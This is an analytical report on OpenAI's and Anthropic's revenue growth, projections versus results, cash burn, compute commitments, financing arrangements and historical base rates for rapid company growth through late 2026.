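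The leaked figures for OpenAI are rounder. Its yearly revenue first passed $1 billion in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, and was roughly $13 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $4.3 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That was almost triple the revenue of a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, which implies about $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and leaves about $5.2 billion of that year's total for the fourth. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the 18% growth in the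 second quarter reported in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

OpenAI's revenue was 2.8 times Anthropic's in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's, although Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI often doesn't. Most of that change happened in the first half of 2026, and in the third quarter the two companies grew at nearly the same rate.

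### Anthropic's projections

In February 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $2.2 billion for that year and $12 billion for 2027 in its base case, and $34.5 billion for 2027 in its high case, according to CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. In October it set run-rate goals of $9 billion for the end of 2025 and, for 2026, $20 billion in a base case or $26 billion in a best case, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. New revenue projections leaked a month later, and The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* listed them for each year up to 2028.

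| Date made | Target | Measure | Projection ($ billion) | Result or current standing ($ billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2025 | Revenue | 2.2 (base) | 4.59 | CNA |
| February 2025 | 2027 | Revenue | 12 (base), 34.5 (high) | Open, but 33.24 in the first nine months of 2026 | CNA |
| October 2025 | End of 2025 | Run rate | 9 | 9 | Inc. Russia |
| October 2025 | End of 2026 | Run rate | 20 (base), 26 (best) | 81 in October 2026 | Inc. Russia |
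| November 2025 | 2025 | Revenue | 4.7 | 4.59 | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | 2026 | Revenue | 15.2 | 33.24 in the first nine months | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | 2027 | Revenue | 38.9 | Open | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | 2028 | Revenue | up to 70 | Open, since raised | The Decoder |
| 2026 | Q2 2026 | Revenue | at least 10.9 | 11.56 | CNA |
| August 2026 | 2028 | Revenue | 190-200 | Open | CNA |

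Anthropic passed its revenue projection for all of 2026 by the end of June. If its run rate stays at October's $81 billion, the fourth quarter will add about $20 billion and bring the year's revenue to about $53.5 billion. That is 3.5 times the November 2025 projection and well above the high case for 2027. By April, the run rate was over $30 billion, already above the best case for the end of 2026.

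In both its February 2025 and November projections, Anthropic expected its growth to slow much sooner than it did. The February base case had revenue growing by a factor of 5.7 that year, but it grew by a factor of 11.9. The November projections had revenue growing by a factor of 3.2 in 2026, but it is on track to grow by a factor of nearly 12. Because growth compounds, a company that wrongly expects a slowdown underestimates its revenue by more with each further year it projects.

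The company's short-term projections have been accurate. Its November 2025 projection of that year's revenue was about 2% too high, and its projection for the second quarter of 2026 was 6% too low. The accuracy of the 2025 projection isn't very impressive, because ten months of the year were already over.

### OpenAI's projections

In 2024 OpenAI aimed for $100 billion of revenue in 2029, a hundred times its 2023 revenue, according to documents The Decoder described. By June 2025 it had raised the 2029 target to $125 billion, according to Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue*. In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI projected that it would earn $13 billion that year and that revenue would then grow by factors of 2.3, 2 and 1.6 over the next three years. These factors imply about $30 billion for 2026, $60 billion for 2027 and $96 billion for 2028, which reports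 rounded to $100 billion.

In November 2025, OpenAI projected about $200 billion in revenue for 2030, according to Smith's *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (2025). Three months later, it projected more than $280 billion, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026). The table also includes a run-rate goal for December 2026 from Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) and a newer projection for 2027 from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary that is very hostile to OpenAI.

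| Date made | Target | Measure | Projection ($ billion) | Result or current standing ($ billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2029 | Revenue | 100 | Open, since raised | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | 2029 | Revenue | 125 | Open | Finance News Network |
| Q3 2025 | 2025 | Revenue | 13 | about 13 | Epoch AI |
| Q3 2025 | 2026 | Revenue | about 30 | about 22.4 in the first nine months | Epoch AI |
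| Q3 2025 | 2027 | Revenue | about 60 | Open, since raised | Epoch AI |
| Q3 2025 | 2028 | Revenue | about 100 | Open | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | End of 2025 | Run rate | over 20 | over 20 | Inc. Russia |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Revenue | about 200 | Open, since raised | Smith |
| February 2026 | 2030 | Revenue | over 280 | Open | Ghaffary |
| October 2026 | End of 2026 | Run rate | at least 70 | about 50 in November | Infobae |
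| By December 2026 | 2027 | Revenue | about 105 | Open | Freedom Bunker |

Press coverage of the goals for 2025 sometimes mixed run rates with revenue. The Decoder compared OpenAI's $20 billion run-rate goal with Anthropic's $4.7 billion revenue projection and concluded that OpenAI's figure was more than four times as large. Anthropic's run-rate goal for the same date was $9 billion, so OpenAI's run-rate goal was a little over twice as large.

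OpenAI will very probably beat its revenue projection of $30 billion for 2026. It needs only about $7.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that figure, and it earned $10 billion in the third. If the run rate stays at $50 billion until the end of December, OpenAI will earn about $12.5 billion in the quarter and about $35 billion in the year. Its revenue would then have grown by a factor of 2.7 instead of the projected 2.3.

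### OpenAI's missed targets

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year after Anthropic won customers in coding and business software. Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) added that OpenAI had missed another internal target, a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The Journal also reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, worried that slow sales could leave the company unable to pay for future computing contracts.

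Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Friar called this "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters. As quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, they denied disagreeing with each other and said they agreed on buying as much compute as possible, but they did not mention the sales targets.

OpenAI is likely to reach $30 billion in revenue for 2026 even though it missed its monthly targets. If revenue had grown at a steady rate from about $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, reaching that total would have required roughly $6.0 billion, $6.9 billion, $7.9 billion and $9.1 billion in the four quarters of 2026. OpenAI was slightly behind that path in the first two quarters and far ahead of it in the third. Its monthly targets may also have been higher than it needed to reach $30 billion.

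OpenAI fell short a second time in the autumn. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The Journal's sources mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the successor to the model that had lifted sales in September.

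That outlook was probably part of the same plan that OpenAI had shown investors in early October, which projected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. It would be wrong to count the internal outlook and the investor projection as two separate misses. OpenAI could still meet the $70 billion goal, but it would have to grow 40% in December.

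OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing" into a more diversified business, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It said that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. ChatGPT advertising, which launched only this year, has reached a run rate of $3 billion. But the doubling happened before the two flat months, so it does not rebut the report of stalled growth. If advertising grew in October and November while the total stayed level, revenue from another source must have fallen.

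Recognised revenue can still rise during such a pause. OpenAI's run rate climbed through the third quarter and reached $50 billion only near the end of the quarter, so even if it then stayed flat, quarterly revenue would rise from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. OpenAI could therefore truthfully announce record revenue for the fourth quarter even if it had sold no more in December than in September, and the pause would not show up in quarterly revenue until 2027.

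Both companies struggle to predict a quarter's revenue partly because customers switch between them quickly. Freedom Bunker described a Journal chart based on data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. In the chart, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than a large company with a contract, so the chart exaggerates the market's swings. Still, the timing of the swings fits Anthropic's slow third quarter and OpenAI's flat autumn.

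### Do the companies give investors deliberately low figures?

Anthropic beat its projections by so much that it may have set them low on purpose. A company that beats its forecast looks good when it next raises money. Investors in 2025 might also have found an honest forecast of tenfold growth hard to believe.

Some of Amodei's remarks support this suspicion. At a conference in May 2026, he said that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold that year (Deccan Herald, *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*). But its run-rate goals from October 2025 implied growth of only 2.2 to 2.9 times. Anthropic may have raised its plans over the winter, or it may have prepared for more demand than it thought likely, which would be sensible if turning customers away is costly. Otherwise, investors were getting a much lower number than the company used internally.

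However, Anthropic seems to have been surprised by the demand. Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a pace that would multiply them by 80 over a year, and that the company was overwhelmed. Clubic described slow service at busy hours and customers who hit their usage limits sooner than before, while Anthropic hurried to sign new computing deals. If Anthropic had secretly expected this demand, it would presumably have ordered the compute earlier. The 80-fold pace didn't last. The run rate grew ninefold from December 2025 to October 2026, so Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth may turn out to be quite a good forecast for the year.

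Anthropic's high case from February 2025 is harder to explain as a deliberate underestimate. The company had little reason to understate a figure meant to show investors how well things could go, yet it will pass its high case for 2027 a year early. The company more likely expected growth to slow as it got bigger, as growth usually does, and misjudged when that would happen.

OpenAI's record does not fit the theory well. Its projections for 2025 were almost exactly right, and its projection for 2026 looks only moderately low. In October 2026, shortly after investors learned that its run rate was $20 billion lower than they had thought, OpenAI gave them a year-end goal that required 40% growth in three months. A company trying to set an easy target would not have chosen that goal. Reassuring investors was more urgent then, and companies that sell shares based on future revenue always have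 some reason to project more of it.

Deliberate caution may explain part of the gap at Anthropic, but there is little sign that AI companies generally project this way. OpenAI's run rate this autumn was well below its projection, so not every AI company's projection can be treated as a minimum.

### Projections for 2028 to 2030

It is too early to check the longer projections, but both companies have kept raising them. Within about a year, OpenAI moved its $100 billion revenue target from 2029 to 2028. It also raised its 2030 figure by at least 40% between November 2025 and February 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast for the five years as a whole by about 27%. If both increases are measured from the same earlier forecast, OpenAI raised its 2030 figure by a larger percentage than its forecast for the earlier years, which can be checked sooner.

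In nine months, Anthropic raised its projection for 2028 revenue from at most $70 billion to between $190 billion and $200 billion. Almost all of the increase comes from a higher starting point, and the company now expects somewhat slower growth than it did in November 2025. Under the November projections, revenue would have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2026 to 2028. Going from a likely $53.5 billion in 2026 to $195 billion in 2028 takes a factor of only 1.9 a year. If Anthropic had applied its old growth factors to this year's likely revenue, it would now be projecting almost $250 billion for 2028.

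OpenAI appears to have done the opposite. In 2025 it projected that revenue would double in 2027. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI now tells investors revenue will triple, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. The flat autumn makes that goal harder to reach. By the formula for yearly revenue, if OpenAI had started 2027 with the $70 billion run rate it projected, it would have had to finish the year at about $150 billion, slightly more than double. Starting from $50 billion, it would have to finish at about $190 billion, nearly four times as high. To meet the older projection of $60 billion for 2027, the run rate would only have to grow from $50 billion to about $72 billion over the year.

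## When do the companies expect to generate cash, and what happens if sales fall short?

OpenAI plans to triple its revenue in 2027 while burning $40 billion of cash that year, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Most of the money goes to compute, which a company has to order long before it knows how many customers it will serve. Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, earlier than it had told investors to expect, but it has promised to pay its suppliers about $900 billion over the next two decades.

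### Ordering compute before demand is known

Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that a new site can need a grid connection, upgrades to the power network and more generating capacity. The owners of scarce capacity can also insist on long contracts, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

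Ordering too little compute loses an AI company customers and also raises its costs. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). OpenAI also had to buy expensive capacity at short notice in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell to 33%, below its 46% target, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reported.

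Ordering too much compute is more dangerous than ordering too little, because customers haven't made a matching commitment to buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic owes its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time. Some large customers, however, have agreed to minimum spending for a year or more.

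### Amodei's model of profit

In the same February 2026 interview, Amodei described an imaginary AI company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to run models for customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half to train new models. Its profit is $50 billion.

The company decides in advance to spend $100 billion on compute, but the share used for inference depends on customer demand. The table shows what happens when demand differs from the forecast.

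| Demand | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute for customers ($ billion) | Compute left for training ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| A third lower | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| As forecast | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A third higher | 200 | 67 | 33 | 100 |

If demand is a third lower, the profit disappears, and if it is a third higher, the profit doubles. Amodei concluded that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. He didn't think AI companies invest for years, then become profitable and stay that way.

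In the table, the company does the least training in its most profitable year, which could leave it with a weaker model the next year. It could protect its research by turning away the extra customers, but then its profit would stay at $50 billion.

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 are a partial check on the model. The company took in $1.82 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, better than the model's $1.50, but still had an operating loss of $693 million. The model leaves out all costs other than compute, such as salaries, marketing and partners' fees, and these came to about $8 billion at Anthropic, or half of its revenue. Anthropic also used its compute differently than the model assumes. At most 27% went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its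 compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Amodei gave a second example of why the companies were losing money at the time. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and a year later it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model earns $2 billion over its life. But if the company spends $10 billion training the next model in the year those sales come in, it loses $7 billion that year. Amodei expects the losses to end once training costs stop rising so fast, which they must eventually do because the size of the economy limits spending.

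Patel objected that a company that skipped the next model would lose its margins within months because its model would no longer be the best, and Amodei agreed. Training the next model isn't really optional while rivals keep training bigger ones, so the profit on each model is a poor guide to when the whole company will make money.

### Being a year wrong

Patel asked Amodei why he didn't order far more compute if he expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei said he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so the company could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then. Amodei said that with such an order, the company would go bankrupt if the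 growth came a year late or was fivefold instead of tenfold.

If revenue grew fivefold, the run rate at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly compute bill. If it grew tenfold but a year late, the run rate would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Either shortfall would leave losses that no lender would cover.

Amodei's claim that revenue of $800 billion would also be too little to save the company is less convincing. It is true only if the company orders compute worth all of its expected revenue. In his profit model, compute costs two thirds of revenue. A company that expected $1 trillion would order $667 billion of compute, and at $800 billion of revenue it would have $133 billion left for its other costs. Revenue of $250 billion would still ruin it. His argument is therefore strong for large errors, which are easy to make when forecasting exponential growth, but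 weak for an error of 20%. He made a similar point when he called Anthropic's margins the buffer between buying too much and buying too little.

He chose to order enough for strong growth but not for another tenfold year, and he thought some rivals hadn't worked out the risks they were taking. By October 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, far above the $50 billion that fivefold growth would have produced by December, so ordering too little has been the more expensive mistake so far.

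### OpenAI's cash forecasts

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecast of near-term cash burn. The first three forecasts in the table come from The Decoder and the last from Dina, but The Information originally reported all of them. Negative numbers are cash burn, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 | Forecast in December 2026 |
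|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn a net $27 billion from 2026 to 2029. A year later it expected to burn $218 billion over the same four years. It also moved its first expected year of positive cash flow from 2029 to 2030, but hardly changed the amount it expected for 2030. *Race to a Trillion* (aicentral, 2026), a newsletter that summarised leaked investor documents in April, put positive cash flow after 2030.

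OpenAI raised its revenue forecasts at the same time, so weak sales don't explain the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) attributed the autumn increase mainly to the cost of compute and to OpenAI's plan to spend nearly $100 billion on its own data centres and chips.

In early 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $218 billion before its cash flow turned positive. It expected to spend about three times as much, $665 billion, on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that for training. People sometimes mistake the $665 billion for cumulative cash burn, but burn is only the part of spending that customers' payments don't cover, and those payments would cover much of the $665 billion.

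In July 2026 OpenAI gave investors another forecast, which the Financial Times obtained. For 2026 through 2030, the company expected revenue of $840 billion, compute and infrastructure costs of $856 billion, and negative free cash flow of $278 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected $262 billion of other spending, and that in May it had forecast a burn of $305 billion. The July burn was lower than May's but well above the early 2026 forecast, which adds up to $179 billion for the same five years. In February OpenAI had also told investors that its compute would cost around $600 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

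The $278 billion burn is the difference between much larger costs and revenue, so a small percentage change in either would change it a lot. If revenue were 10% lower and costs stayed the same, the burn would rise by 30%, to $362 billion.

The December forecast puts 2026 cash burn at $45 billion, 80% more than OpenAI expected early in the year. Revenue will probably be $35 billion instead of $30 billion, so spending must have overshot by more than the burn did. Total spending, roughly revenue plus burn, rose from $55 billion to $80 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) linked the higher burn to sharply rising hardware costs.

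OpenAI has lowered its expected burn for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion. The total for the two years has barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, so the company may have just brought some spending forward. But the lower burn for 2027 also depends on revenue of $105 billion, up from the roughly $62 billion OpenAI expected early in 2026. If revenue reached only $62 billion and spending stayed as planned, the burn would be $83 billion. OpenAI could cut some of that spending, but not the part it owes under contract.

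### How much money does OpenAI still need?

In November 2025, the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). The bank expected 44% of the world's adults to use OpenAI's products by then, and revenue to exceed $213 billion in 2030. But it also expected cloud and AI infrastructure to cost $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030.

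HSBC also listed ways to close the gap. If 20% of users paid for a subscription instead of 10%, OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, which is nearly enough. It could also sell more advertising or use its compute more efficiently. The bank thought borrowing might be the hardest option, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed so much for AI that investors were getting nervous.

OpenAI's later figures suggest that HSBC was about right on the size of the funding gap, although in July 2026 OpenAI expected both much more revenue in 2030 ($350 billion) and higher spending on compute than HSBC had. OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion in cash, so burning $278 billion through 2030 would have left it $238 billion short. In March it raised $122 billion, which reduces the gap to about $116 billion. CNA reported that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028.

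OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, which should cover the rest of 2026 and the $40 billion burn projected for 2027. The remainder would not cover the $85 billion that OpenAI, in early 2026, expected to burn in 2028. Raising money has also become harder. The company cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by early December it had raised only about $15 billion. Dina reported that OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

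OpenAI has said little in response to questions about its spending. When someone asked Altman on a podcast in autumn 2025 how OpenAI would pay for so much compute, he answered, "Enough." OpenAI declined to comment on the forecast that it would burn $278 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*, whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. It also did not immediately respond to Reuters about the $45 billion forecast for 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

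### Anthropic's early cash and its $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic had told investors that it would become profitable in 2028. In February 2026, Amodei warned that this was very uncertain and said a profit was possible that year if revenue grew fast enough. It did, and Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. This fits his model, in which a company that underestimates demand makes a profit.

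Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, and operations still brought in about $2.6 billion of cash. Hindustan Times reported that Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected another profitable quarter or two and then more losses. Anthropic warned that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

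Anthropic's free cash flow looked good partly because it rented nearly all of its compute. Tully noted that it is now starting to buy chips for data centres that other companies run. Buying chips means paying up front, while renting spreads the cost over years, so Anthropic's free cash flow could turn negative even if customers keep spending as much as before.

This is compatible with the net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, because most of that loss came from the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes. Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion through notes worth a fixed number of shares. If the share price triples, the notes are worth about $30 billion, and the company records the extra $20 billion as a loss but doesn't pay it to anyone. When the investors take their shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of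 the company.

Anthropic's charge for this was $72.4 billion. The rest of the $80.7 billion was an operating loss of $0.7 billion and about $7.7 billion in other items outside its operations. The operating loss included non-cash costs, such as paying employees in shares. Tully calculated that without these costs, Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion.

Anthropic's net loss for the year had reached $104 billion by the end of September, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Mowshowitz suggested treating the notes as shares already and ignoring these losses. He also pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, a difference of $10 billion. OpenAI expects to burn more than four times that amount in 2026 alone.

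### Why counts of Anthropic's compute commitments differ

Anthropic's October prospectus described its large compute contracts but left the table of total obligations blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Reuters had already seen a confidential draft. Anthropic published its own total on November 2. A later count by Barron's, in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), was slightly higher.

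| Amount ($ billion) | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 441 | The 70% of seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| 518 | Expected spending with six partners, from the confidential draft | CNA |
| 630 | The full value of the seven contracts | Tully |
| up to 807 | All agreements, including conditional ones | The Indian Express |
| 895.4 | Anthropic's own total of contractual obligations | National Law Review |
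| 900.9 | Long-term purchase commitments and leases | Mint |

The $518 billion, for example, combines commitments that bind Anthropic to different degrees. It consists of $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chipmaker Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI, and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The first four total $414 billion, or 80%, and Anthropic must pay nearly all of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it must pay them the difference. The SpaceX agreement has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

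The $895.4 billion leaves out deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, mostly for Google's chips. With those deals included, the company plans to spend more than $1 trillion if things go well. A figure like the $441 billion is more useful for estimating what Anthropic would owe if its sales collapsed, though it predates the November total.

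Anthropic has defended the spending by telling investors that future demand for AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

### What would a shortfall do to Anthropic?

About $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and $447.5 billion in total is due before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first year's payments are smaller than Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030.

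If Anthropic's 2028 revenue reaches the $195 billion it projects, a $116 billion compute bill would take 60% of it. If revenue is $120 billion, the bill would take 97% and leave about $4 billion for everything else. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, the company would be $35 billion a year short before paying salaries. The payments probably start below the $116 billion average and rise, so 2028 might be somewhat easier than this, and later years harder.

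Anthropic could survive such a shortfall for some time. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its commitments are also far smaller than the $1 trillion a year that Amodei said would bankrupt it, and it could at least use idle chips for research. Shareholders would lose money long before the company failed, because the price they paid assumed fast growth.

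Some of Anthropic's financing also gets more expensive if revenue falls short. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash. The notes pay 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Each dollar of debt would then buy about $1.18 worth of shares, at the other shareholders' expense.

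### What would it do to lenders and suppliers?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment. If the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will make up the difference.

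Suppose Anthropic defaults when $50 billion of debt is outstanding, and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom has guaranteed $36.25 billion, so it pays the $16.25 billion of that amount not covered by the sale, and the banks and investors lose $13.75 billion. If the chips sell for $40 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the banks and investors lose $10 billion. The banks and investors bear losses of up to 27.5% of the outstanding debt, and Broadcom bears anything beyond that, up to about $43 billion.

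Those chips might sell badly. They are Google's specialised processors, which Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considered harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak everywhere, so Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantee just as it was losing chip orders. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom has also backed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by an earlier company of this kind. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

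The big cloud companies are less exposed. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Problems could also start with the suppliers. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists the risk that its partners can't borrow enough to buy the chips, which would leave Anthropic without capacity it was counting on, even if its own sales were fine.

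### Suppliers that are also investors

Many of these suppliers own part of the companies that buy from them. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier can invest in an AI company and get the money back as sales. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale when the company went public. Most of them also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic.

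The arrangement can make demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier invests $5 billion and the AI company spends it all on that supplier's chips, the supplier reports $5 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for AI. At Anthropic, though, the $26 billion would cover only about 3% of its commitments, so nearly all of the money has to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders.

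A bigger concern is that the suppliers' profits now depend on the AI companies both as customers and as investments. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake, and Alphabet had $10.7 billion of gains on shares, partly from Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the same quarter. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, both companies could lose money on their shares and sell less compute than they had hoped.

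Amazon also put up $50 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. But aicentral reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 at the earliest. If it did neither, it would still have to find roughly $151 billion by 2030, instead of $116 billion.

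## Has any company grown as fast as the projections require?

OpenAI and Anthropic can only pay for the compute they have ordered if their revenue keeps growing very fast. OpenAI's projection for 2027 requires revenue to triple. Anthropic's projection for 2028 requires it to nearly double two years in a row, and Goldman Sachs's forecast for Anthropic requires 84% growth a year until 2030. One way to judge such figures is to check the base rate, which is how often comparable companies have grown that fast. Researchers who did this in late 2025 and early 2026 found no company that had grown as fast as OpenAI was projecting. Anthropic then outgrew most of their examples within a year.

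### From $1 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for US companies in the past fifty years that had grown as quickly as OpenAI, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers. Four had gone from less than $1 billion of revenue to more than $10 billion within three years. Google did it from 2002 to 2005, Uber from 2014 to 2017, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy from 2015 to 2018. The vaccine maker Moderna did it during the pandemic and was the only one clearly faster than OpenAI. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and the others have never passed $40 billion.

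Growing from about $10 billion to $100 billion took much longer. Epoch found seven US companies that did it within ten years, growing by a median of about 30% a year. The fastest company it found anywhere was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 58% |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 39% |
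| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 33% |
| Walmart | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 10 | 26% |
| OpenAI's 2025 projection (from $13 billion) | 3 | 97% |

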